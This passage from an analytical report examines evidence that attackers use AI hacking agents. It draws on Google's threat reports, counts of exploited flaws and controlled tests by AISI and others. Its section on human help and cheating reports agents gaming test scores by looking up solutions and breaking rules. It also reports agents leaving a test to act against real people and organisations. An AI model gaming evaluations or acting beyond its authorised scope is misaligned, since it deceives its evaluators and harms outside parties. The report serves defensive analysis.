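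*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reproduces a chart from the November edition called the "LLM maturity timeline". Google's analysts put the threat at Stage 5, which The Hill defines as AI models having carried out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. The coverage doesn't define the other stages or make clear whether Stage 5 is the last. Google's earlier reports suggest that the lower stages might range from chatbots that help with research to malware that calls a model, but this is a guess.

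The coverage also leaves out Google's reasons for choosing Stage 5, though several cases in the edition could support it. GTIG saw several threat actors use free hacking agents during real intrusions. Matthews reports that attackers used one of these agents, Cairn, against targets that included the American aerospace sector, and scanned organisations across Asia with a tool based on another, PentAGI. The PentAGI case would not be enough by itself, because scanning is only one attack stage. The case of exploit_agent, which found flaws by studying patches and then attacked them, would probably be enough.

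By the same definition, attackers had reached Stage 5 more than a year before November 2026. GTG-1002's agents covered more than two attack stages in September 2025, and the agents in the six-hour theft covered two in spring 2026.

The chart's name suggests a list of milestones. Once somebody has carried out a Stage 5 attack, that milestone stands even if nobody repeats it. The scale therefore records the most advanced attack Google knows about and doesn't show what a typical attacker does. The Hill describes Stage 5 as a "threat level", which sounds like something that could later be lowered.

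The most advanced attack may have been a trial. Markovic reports that a comment in exploit_agent's settings called the system a "pilot", which suggests that the operator may not have considered the automated part finished, even though the attack had real victims.

### The six reports side by side

| Report | Strongest case | Limit Google stated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | State-backed groups using Gemini for research and coding | Higher productivity but no novel capabilities |
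| November 2025 | PROMPTSTEAL, in use against Ukraine | Malware that calls a model was "still nascent" |
| February 2026 | UNC6418's phishing of accounts it had researched with Gemini | No breakthroughs, and no agentic tools seen in real attacks |
| May 2026 | A zero-day exploit probably developed with AI | The exploit needed a valid login and may never have been used |
| September 2026 | Thousands of credentials stolen by agents in under six hours | No fully autonomous zero-day attacks seen against real targets |
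| November 2026 | exploit_agent turning patches into attacks | Some AI-written exploits failed, and the tools left obvious traces |

The table makes the progress look smoother than it was, partly because Google published the reports some time after the events. PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL date from June 2025 but appeared in the November edition. GTIG saw HONESTCUE in September 2025 but first described it in the February 2026 edition, so its appearance there is not evidence that malware had advanced since November.

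### Why the series is a poor measure of growth

Google described a turning point in four of the six reports. In November 2025 it described a new operational phase, and in May 2026 a "significant evolution" in which the model was no longer "merely a passive advisor but an active participant". The September edition's title referred to a move from prompting to autonomy, and the November 2026 edition described a significant threshold.

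Some of these turning points may be the same one. In September, Mandiant (2026) described attackers' shift to agents by calling the model a participant rather than an advisor, almost exactly as Google had in May. This similarity fits a gradual change, with each report describing a little more of it, better than it fits a series of separate thresholds. Google does not claim a turning point every time it publishes, since its January 2025 and February 2026 reports announced none.

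What Google called firsts also belong to different categories. The November 2025 edition reported the first malware to query a model, the May edition the first zero-day developed with AI, and the November 2026 edition the first exploitation without a human in the loop. All three could have happened without any increase in the number of hackers using AI.

To show growth, Google would have to measure the same thing repeatedly. The status column in the November 2025 edition was a good start, because a later edition could have shown whether PROMPTFLUX had moved from "experimental" to "observed in operations". The May 2026 edition listed PROMPTFLUX again, in a table of malware that uses AI to avoid detection, but gave no status. The same table included CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs used against Ukrainian organisations. A model had written harmless filler to disguise their code, such as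 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting. PROMPTFLUX uses AI differently, by calling a model itself, so a longer list would not have meant that more malware was calling models.

Google also widened its search over this period. The January 2025 report dealt with the misuse of Gemini. By November 2025, Google said its findings covered the broader threat landscape, and the May 2026 edition combined Gemini's records with Mandiant's investigations and GTIG's research. PROMPTSTEAL used a model hosted by another company, so Google could not have found it from Gemini's logs alone. The wider search may therefore explain some of the difference between the first two reports. It explains later changes less well, since the search was already broad by then.

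The most serious gap is that none of the reports states what share of attacks used agents. In May, Google described attackers' "industrial-scale application" of AI but gave no total. The closest it came to a figure was saying that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits, but one group's activity doesn't show that attackers in general were using AI on an industrial scale.

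Google probably could have provided better numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) drew on GTIG's data to analyse more than 12,000 real attempts, from 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic gives each malicious user of Claude a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user is, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. Such scores don't count agents either, but a company that calculated them the same way every quarter could show whether misuse was becoming more serious.

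Mandiant's case files could show what share of break-ins involved AI agents, which Google's reports don't give. Suppose Mandiant investigated 500 break-ins each quarter and found that hackers had used agents in one of them in the spring and five in the autumn. Agent use would have become five times as common, but 99% of the autumn break-ins would still not have involved agents. Google's reports are compatible with those figures and with much higher ones.

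### Limits that Google later withdrew

Google's statements about what attackers had not done are a better test of change than its claims that something was a first, because Google can choose the category of a first after finding the case. It says what attackers have not done before it knows of a case, so anyone can check later whether the statement still holds.

Google's January 2025 finding that attackers had become more productive but had gained no novel abilities held until November 2025. Its February 2026 statement about agentic tools held for three months, until the May edition reported attacks with Hexstrike and Strix. The limit on zero-days reported in September still holds, but exploit_agent's attacks on patched flaws mean there is now less that Google has never seen attackers automate.

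Hexstrike appears in three of the reports, which makes it the closest thing to a repeated measurement. In the February report, APT31 mentioned a trial of it to Gemini, possibly as a cover story. In the May report, an attacker was using it against real companies. By the November report, it was one of several free hacking agents that Google had seen attackers run.

Google dropped some of the limits it had reported on what AI does for attackers, but it kept the one on online influence campaigns. In February 2026 it wrote that AI had created no breakthrough capabilities for such campaigns. It repeated the statement almost word for word in May, and in September it again reported faster writing and translation without a major leap. This is evidence against the objection that a security company will always find its old limits out of date because news of a worse threat attracts customers. Fake news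 alarms the public at least as much as stolen credentials do, so a company that only wanted to raise the alarm could have dropped this limit too.

The comparison is imperfect because GTIG can watch influence campaigns on the open internet, but it learned about the most advanced hacking agents from a client's systems and from servers that attackers forgot to secure. One lucky discovery can lead GTIG to withdraw a limit on hacking. Even so, the withdrawn limits and the record of Hexstrike make it likely that more of the attackers GTIG watches began using agents in live operations during 2026, though they aren't enough to tell how many.

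In late 2025, Google predicted that attackers would increasingly adopt agents in 2026 and automate steps throughout an attack, according to MSSP Alert. Google's own later reports are weak confirmation because Google is assessing its own prediction, but CISA's response to numerous incidents involving hacking agents supports it independently. In the same forecast, Google predicted that attackers' use of AI would go from "the exception to the norm", but readers can't check that against the trackers without knowing what share of attacks involve AI.

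Google now predicts, in a passage Markovic quotes, that attacks with these frameworks will need fewer people and become stealthier. If this is right, the trackers will become harder to interpret, because fewer cases in a future edition could mean either that attackers have lost interest in agents or that they have become better at hiding them.

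## Counts of exploited software flaws and the speed of attacks

Google's trackers don't include the share of attacks that involve agents, but Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) does count software flaws and how many of them attackers exploit. If AI is making exploits much easier to produce, those counts should be rising. GTIG published them on 30 September 2026 in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, which covers January 2025 to August 2026.

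*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. GTIG had seen attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but the number exploited was also growing.

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws, monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
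| Exploited flaws that GTIG rates High Risk | 28 | 75 |
| Exploited zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 |

In August alone, GTIG counted 22 exploited zero-days.

Markovic later summarised the analysis as finding that disclosures and exploits "nearly doubled" between January and August. Disclosures rose slightly more than that. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports monthly averages for exploits that show a rise of about 70% on 2025. Exploitation may have nearly doubled within 2026, but the coverage gives no figure for January alone.

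High Risk flaws account for all of the growth. Attackers exploited 99 other flaws in the twelve months of 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods. GTIG rates a flaw High Risk if attackers can exploit it reliably, often on a wide scale and without major obstacles. Such flaws suit automated attacks, but also every other kind. Attackers also had more of them to choose from, as disclosures of High Risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

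The Record reports that GTIG attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The averages partly support this. If GTIG counted both kinds of flaw in the same way, exploited patched flaws rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. The rise in zero-days is more than a third, though Woollacott calls it marginal.

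### How a flaw gets into the count

A disclosure usually means a new entry in the CVE list, a numbered public catalogue of known flaws. The total depends on how hard people look and what they choose to publish. A few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, produced many of the 2026 disclosures. Submissions to the US government's flaw database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, so the growth began long before hackers had useful agents.

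GTIG can count a flaw as exploited only after someone notices an attack, works out which flaw the attacker used and shares the finding, which can take months. Suppose a thief enters a hotel chain's booking system in August through a flaw that nobody else knows about, and investigators identify the flaw in November. It was a zero-day in August, but GTIG could not have counted it in a September report. Tarre (2026), in *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*, notes that Google's totals may change as past incidents come to light.

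Better detection also raises the count. If the hotel chain starts using AI to search its old records, it may find break-ins it would once have missed, and exploited flaws will appear to increase even if attackers have changed nothing.

The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks. A flaw adds one to the total whether a spy uses it once against one ministry or criminals use it against 5,000 shops.

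### How unusual was August?

Statisticians often use the Poisson distribution for events that happen independently and at a steady average rate, such as calls to a lifeboat station. With an average of 11 a month, the probability of exactly k events in a month is:

P(k) = e^(−11) × 11^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. The formula gives a probability of about 0.0012 for exactly 22. Adding the probabilities for 23, 24 and so on gives about 0.00225, or one chance in 440, for a month of 22 or more.

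Otto describes the average of 11 as the monthly figure from "earlier in 2026", but Woollacott says it covers January to August, which includes August's 22. If Woollacott is right, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, and the chance of a month like August falls to about one in 3,000.

August also looks less remarkable once we account for the fact that we singled it out as the highest of eight months. With an average of 11 a month, the chance that at least one of the eight would reach 22 is about one in 56.

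Zero-days also aren't independent, because attackers often need two flaws, one to get in and another to take control. Riley reports that attackers chained two zero-days in PaperCut's print management software in late August, and one such campaign can add two to the month's count. If zero-days always came in pairs, 22 flaws would be 11 pairs, compared with a monthly average of 5.5 pairs. The chance of 11 or more pairs is about one in 40 for a given month, and nearly one in five for at least one month out of eight. Most zero-days probably don't come in pairs, so the true chance for a given month is lower than one in 40, but it is still higher than one in 440.

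The eight-month total is better evidence of a real increase. An average of 11 zero-days a month comes to about 88 by the end of August. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in all of 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. At the same rate, 2026 would end with about 132.

### Why the odds don't point to AI

A small probability would mean only that the rate had probably risen. Attackers' use of AI could have raised it, but so could better detection or one unusually busy group.

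Defenders' own use of AI is an alternative explanation that is particularly hard to rule out, because it would have grown over the same months. Suppose intruders working without AI have been exploiting a flaw in a file-transfer program since July. A researcher's AI agent finds the flaw, and the program's maker then checks its customers' records and discovers the intrusions. GTIG can now count a zero-day that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

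Defenders' discoveries can also give attackers new flaws to exploit. Hacktron AI, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. GTIG saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week. The groups stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. None of the six is reported to have used AI.

According to Markovic, half of the flaws that GTIG thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG attributes this to research programmes pointing their agents at sensitive software, so it doesn't prove that AI is better than people at finding dangerous flaws. The comparison is also incomplete because CVE entries have no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE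 number.

GTIG is also cautious about the cause, saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on patched flaws than to look for zero-days. One way to test this would be to compare kinds of software. If attackers are using AI to study fixes, as exploit_agent did, exploitation should have risen faster in software whose code anyone can read, such as WordPress plugins, than in closed products. The test would have to account for how many flaws researchers had found in each kind, because defenders' AI also works best on code it can read.

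### What minus seven days means

Mandiant measures time to exploit from the release of a patch to the first known attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the average at minus seven days. A negative number means the attack came before the patch, so each zero-day pulls the average down.

Kutscher says the average time from patch to exploitation, minus seven days, means that exploitation "routinely" happens before a patch exists. That may well be true, but the average alone can't establish it, because a few long-hidden zero-days could produce the same result. For example, if attackers exploited four flaws 3, 5, 10 and 12 days after the patch and a fifth 65 days before it, the average would also be minus seven days.

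ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* explains that Mandiant's reported average of five days for 2023 excludes 15 outliers, and that including them raises the average to 47 days. ProjectDiscovery also attributes the negative averages for 2024 and 2025 to zero-days.

The measure is therefore a poor way to detect a system like exploit_agent, which can't start until a patch exists. Suppose such a system exploits five more flaws, each one day after its patch. The average for all ten flaws is then minus three days, so attackers appear to have slowed down even though they have become much faster. The median time for patched flaws alone would be more useful.

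The figures in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) are also too early to reflect the agents. They come from investigations from January to December 2025, before the six-hour theft and the release of ARTEX. Attackers used exploits to get in for only 32% of the intrusions, so even a large change in how quickly they exploit flaws would not affect most break-ins of the kind Mandiant investigates.

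The harm from faster exploitation depends on how quickly organisations install fixes. If a garden centre takes 60 days to install one, it is exposed for 55 days when attacks start on day five and for 59 when they start on day one. A bank that installs the same fix in three days goes from no exposure to two days. Faster attacks therefore take away most of the advantage of repairing quickly, while organisations that repair slowly were already exposed for weeks.

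### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A count of published exploits can overstate a threat. Hundreds of supposed exploits for PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws fixed on 21 October 2026, appeared within days, but Otto reports that most of them did not work.

The actual attacks were much harder to confirm. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported that intruders had used the flaws against a European government agency and reached password data and two-factor authentication secrets within two hours. It later withdrew part of this account. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), Unit 42 still says that somebody attacked the agency and that a vulnerable PHP application was involved, but it can't confirm that the intruders got in through these flaws.

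Unit 42 also suspected that an AI agent had worked inside the agency's network, partly because the intruder's commands labelled each part of their output in a way a model could easily read. This is weak evidence, since programmers often label output so that scripts can sort it.

The security company CYFIRMA described a campaign that looked for vulnerable PHP servers and that it linked, with moderate confidence, to North Korea. The campaign used 21 hijacked machines to scan 216 targets, including government bodies, banks and airports, slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. Such scans may be preparation for a break-in, but they don't show that one happened.

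Attackers did more documented damage with the PaperCut flaws. Riley reports that a campaign tracked by the security company GreyNoise hit hundreds of organisations four days after the flaws were disclosed. The attackers are believed to have used language models to write their exploits, but this has not been established.

Exploits that don't work still take up defenders' time. If testing each one takes 20 minutes, 300 of them take 100 hours. A security team can't safely ignore them all, because one that works may be among them.

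## Controlled tests of hacking agents

Researchers who run a hacking agent themselves can count its failures and log everything a person did to help. A criminal's server rarely has a record of how often an agent failed, and counts of exploited flaws can't show what AI contributed. Controlled tests can establish whether agents are capable of what Google says hackers used them to do, but they can't establish whether hackers actually used them that way.

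### Ten professionals and a university network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues hired ten security professionals to look for weaknesses in a large research university's computer science networks, and gave AI agents the same job. The networks had about 8,000 machines. The professionals started with ordinary student accounts, received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours.

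The researchers tested six existing agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it.

Each confirmed flaw earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and how hard it was to exploit. Anyone who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. For example, a critical flaw rated 3 for finding and 5 for exploiting would earn 16 points with a working attack and 10 without one.

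| Place | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

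The other three agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while scanning. GPT-5 ranked seventh, eleventh or last depending on the software around it, so it is hard to judge what an attacker can do with a model from its name alone.

The scoring formula made little difference to the main result. The better version of ARTEMIS would have ranked second if scored on severity alone and third if scored on difficulty alone.

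The study's summary compares an agent costing $18 an hour with a professional paid $60 on average, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both agent figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the cost of the researcher who watched the agents the whole time.

ARTEMIS reported more false findings than most of the professionals did. It sometimes announced that a default password had worked when the site had only returned it to the login page. Such an error would waste a client's time but matter less to a thief, who would soon discover that the password was useless. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical screens and tended to report a minor flaw and move on, missing a worse one on the same machine. Its reliance on text commands helped once, when it got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't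 load the page.

Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. With the hints, it found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it had more trouble recognising what was worth attacking than carrying out the attack. The instruction files in Google's six-hour case may have worked like these hints.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. This helped both the professionals and the agents, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects any estimate of how a real attack would go. A test with ten professionals on one network is too small to establish how agents compare with professionals in general.

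### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The models in that study were old by the end of 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested newer ones on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, rather than to a fixed amount of time. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

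In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a Chinese open-weight model.

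| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |

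Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. An agent with a true success rate of 45% would complete exactly three attacks in ten about 17% of the time and exactly six about 16%, so the two versions of Mythos Preview could be equally good. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier result of two complete attacks for GPT-5.5. AISI's May figure is three, but the difference means very little. The rise in average steps from 16 to 28.5 is firmer evidence of progress because the average also includes the steps completed in failed attempts.

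The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second network, an industrial system called "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, becoming the first model to complete it.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests. The public versions have them on, so most attackers can't use the strongest models as freely as the testers did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

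Several attackers in other investigators' cases used DeepSeek models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through the 32 steps as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. But a full-length attempt cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. AISI puts the best open-weight models it tested four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

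At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, a criminal who doesn't care which company pays could attack 200 networks as weak as this one and take over about 20. Real networks may be harder, because "The Last Ones" was designed to have a route to the end.

### When somebody defends the network

AISI said in April that it would test agents against active defenders, but the posts on its site in late November included no results from a defended range. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They ran the same attacking agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, with and without AI defenders. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the experiments with imitated hacking groups.

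On two of the practice networks, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect "flags", pieces of text planted on the machines as proof of a break-in. Without a defender, it took all 6 flags on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one. With a defender on a single machine, it still took 4 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 on the large one. When defenders protected every machine, it took none.

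The defenders on the large network won by blocking incoming connections until every server was unreachable, which would lose a real shop its customers. The researchers scored the defenders only on flags, so they lost no points for cutting off legitimate users. The defenders also had the advantage of administrators' passwords and a full description of the network.

The results were less one-sided in two more realistic exercises, where the defender had a 30-minute head start. In a military intelligence scenario, adding the defender reduced the number of machines the attacker controlled from all 16 to none. In a corporate scenario with a defender, the attacker took three times as long and still compromised more than half as many machines as it did without one. A smaller defending model did no better there than no defender, partly because it locked itself out. In the experiments with imitated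 groups, attacking agents beat AI defenders on the business network every time. A defender can stop an agent, but it is still unknown how often this would happen in a real company.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a test that comes closer to a break-in with a stolen account. Agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to a copy of AISI's cloud research platform, which had the same defences as the original but held no real data. One model combined five steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150 in fees. AISI's engineers had not known about the weakness and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

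One basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one noticed some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. The basic system's failure is useful evidence for the six-hour theft, where the intruder's agents also worked inside a cloud environment, because it shows that a company can have an alarm system running and get no alerts. AISI doesn't say whether anyone would have responded to the advanced system's alerts in time.

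Agents also seem to be improving more slowly at evading detection than at attacking. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on multi-stage attacks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On tasks that required evading detection, the rate rose only from 51% to 52%.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

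*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate abilities.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, at three to 13 months, but even three months would be a real jump. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

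Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies so they could secure their software, and the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them.

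The maintainers of the software project curl had already searched their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools. Curl is unusually well checked, so this result is weak evidence of what the model would find in less-checked software, such as a small company's booking system. A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget.

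Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That could still save defenders a lot of time.

The jump in models' ability to write exploits matters more for Google's account of exploit_agent, because a patch already points to the flaw. UK AISI and CAISI gave models descriptions of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. On average, the best models turned 20 of them into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose. Kimi K3 managed none. A missing permission check in a WordPress plugin is usually much easier to exploit than a browser flaw, so exploit_agent may not have needed the best model for every job.

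Models have also improved at finding unknown flaws since Epoch AI's review. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. When the model found a flaw in a browser, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections.

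OpenAI claims more for the model than Irregular does. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Irregular found that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. Both can be right, since many companies protect their systems well without fully hardening them.

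### Human help and cheating

In a controlled test, researchers know exactly how much help an agent had from people, which is unclear in Google's cases. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues started each attack with one message, gave the agent no tactical advice, and sometimes had to type "continue" when it stopped to wait.

In AISI's cloud exercise, asking a model to read the source code was the quickest method to set up, but it produced so many exaggerated warnings that experienced engineers had to spend longer sorting them than with any other method. A criminal without that expertise could easily waste days on the wrong ones.

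Agents can also inflate their test scores by cheating. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests, an agent seemed to have captured 19 of 27 flags, but only 14 counted because it had looked up published solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study broke the rules in some hacking tests.

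In another case, AISI was comparing two simulated networks over 122 runs with seven models when agents left the test and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nobody had told them to do this, so the incident, like the Hugging Face breach, is evidence that agents can act against real targets without a human operator.

### What the tests mean for Google's claims

The six-hour theft looks well within agents' abilities. ARTEMIS, using models from 2025, scanned a large network and attacked several machines at once, and newer models can complete attacks that would take an expert 20 hours. But nobody has tested agents on a mass theft of credentials from many organisations, so the tests can't be used to estimate how much faster the agents were than a person.

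They also make exploit_agent plausible, especially when it used commercial models, but they don't show whether its exploits worked on the French sites.

GTIG said in September that it had not seen agents find and exploit zero-days in real attacks, but GPT-6 Astra did both in Irregular's tests that month. GTIG's statement is therefore best read as describing what attackers were doing rather than what agents could do. Attackers may have lacked access to such a capable model or found patched flaws easier to exploit.

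AISI's cloud exercise only partly supports Google's description of attack frameworks as noisy, because the basic alarm system missed everything. Irregular's flat evasion scores don't support Google's prediction that such attacks will become stealthier, but those scores come from two models and a small set of tasks.

The tests may underestimate patient attackers. AISI expects its scores to keep rising with a larger budget, and a real intruder can wait weeks for an employee to make a mistake. Many intruders also buy a working password before they start, whereas in a test the agent is either given access or has to find its own. The tests may also overestimate attackers, because a real intruder may face staff who notice and respond. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

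These tests provide no evidence about how many hackers use agents, whether China-linked groups are ahead, or who was behind any of Google's cases, because a model that completes all 32 steps in a laboratory would do so even if no criminal had ever used it.

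## How defenders answered the claim that all attackers use AI

Controlled tests can't show how many hackers use AI. When the September edition came out, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told the press that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations had benefited.

The claim that all attackers use AI was a working assumption by GTIG's chief analyst rather than a count. The Hacker News attributes the quotation to a statement shared with it, and none of the outlets that printed it says how many groups GTIG examined or what share of them used AI. The analyst's judgement still deserves some weight, because GTIG sees far more hostile activity than most organisations do.

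The words "in some capacity" also make the claim much weaker than it sounds. A fraudster who has a chatbot correct one email uses AI in some capacity, and so does a spy who reads the AI summary at the top of a page of search results. Suppose ten of 200 hacking groups run agents and the other 190 use AI only for translation and research. Hultquist's statement would be true, as it would be if 150 of them ran agents.

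Hultquist spoke of agents mostly in the future tense. He said AI "will be especially challenging as it is applied agentically", and that criminals would be drawn to attacks too fast for defenders to respond to. ITPro put his quotation in a headline beside a warning about automated attacks, which could lead readers to think every attacker already runs them.

The claim that all attackers have benefited is stronger and has less support. The beginners in Cisco Talos' logs had capable models but still produced malware that did very little.

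Hultquist had made a similar inference in May, after Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that for every such case Google can trace, "there are probably many more out there". That is reasonable, because a careful criminal would delete the textbook comments and invented severity score that pointed to AI in the first case, but "many more" is too vague to show how common such cases are.

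### Whether to plan on it

Disproving Hultquist's assumption would require finding a threat actor that never uses AI, and a group's absence from Gemini's logs would not prove that. Google has made claims that are easier to test, and a single good case was enough to make one of them outdated. In an earlier post about Big Sleep, its agent for finding software flaws, Google wrote that it had not seen "anything like an agentic attacker or an agentic attack".

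A company can still plan on an assumption it can't test if it would lose little by being wrong. Suppose a dental supplier teaches its staff to spot fake invoices by their clumsy English. If it assumes every fraudster has a chatbot, it will tell staff to phone a known number before changing anyone's bank details. The call takes five minutes and also catches fraudsters who write well without help.

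Some people in the industry expect attacks much worse than well-written fake invoices. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, predicts "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two", according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence. Mandia now runs Armadin, an AI security company that stands to gain business if people believe his prediction.

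The main practical objection to assuming that all attackers use AI is that it may draw money away from basic security. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in December 2025 that old systems, misconfigured cloud environments and known flaws "remain significant concerns", according to a SecurityWeek article that Fixed Intel reposted. Hansen also recommended that defenders use AI to work faster.

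A hospice with £40,000 to spend, for example, could either buy an AI monitoring service or replace the unsupported server that holds its donors' records and give every employee a physical login key. If attackers use AI to look for known flaws, they will find that server sooner, so Hultquist's assumption is a reason to replace it first. But a salesperson could use the same assumption to sell the monitoring service. There is a risk that organisations will make the mistake of buying the service first, but the coverage gives no example of one that has.

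On balance, the assumption that all attackers use AI is sensible for deciding how staff should check an email or a payment. It is a poor basis for a budget, because it doesn't show how many attackers use AI in ways that would require a new defence.

### What Google changed, and what practitioners said

Google shut down accounts and other assets behind several of the campaigns described in the September edition. According to Mitchell, it also used what it had learned to improve its models' safety systems and its internal security.

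Google says it protects Gemini with classifiers and with safeguards inside the model. A classifier is a separate program that checks whether a request or an answer looks harmful, and a company can usually update one without retraining the model. Safeguards inside the model affect how it responds to requests that get past the classifier. Both have trouble with requests that look innocent, such as the one the HONESTCUE malware sent to Gemini.

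Closing an account stops an attacker only until they open another, and some attackers have automated opening accounts. In its May tracker, Google suggested that AI companies look for network traffic from programs that pool many accounts, so that they can find those accounts together. Google hasn't said how many of the people it bans come back.

Google also built defences against the distillation of Gemini. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying they work in real time and "degrade the performance" of the copies. The article doesn't explain how. If the method involves giving suspected copiers worse answers, an honest customer who sends very many questions could get worse answers too.

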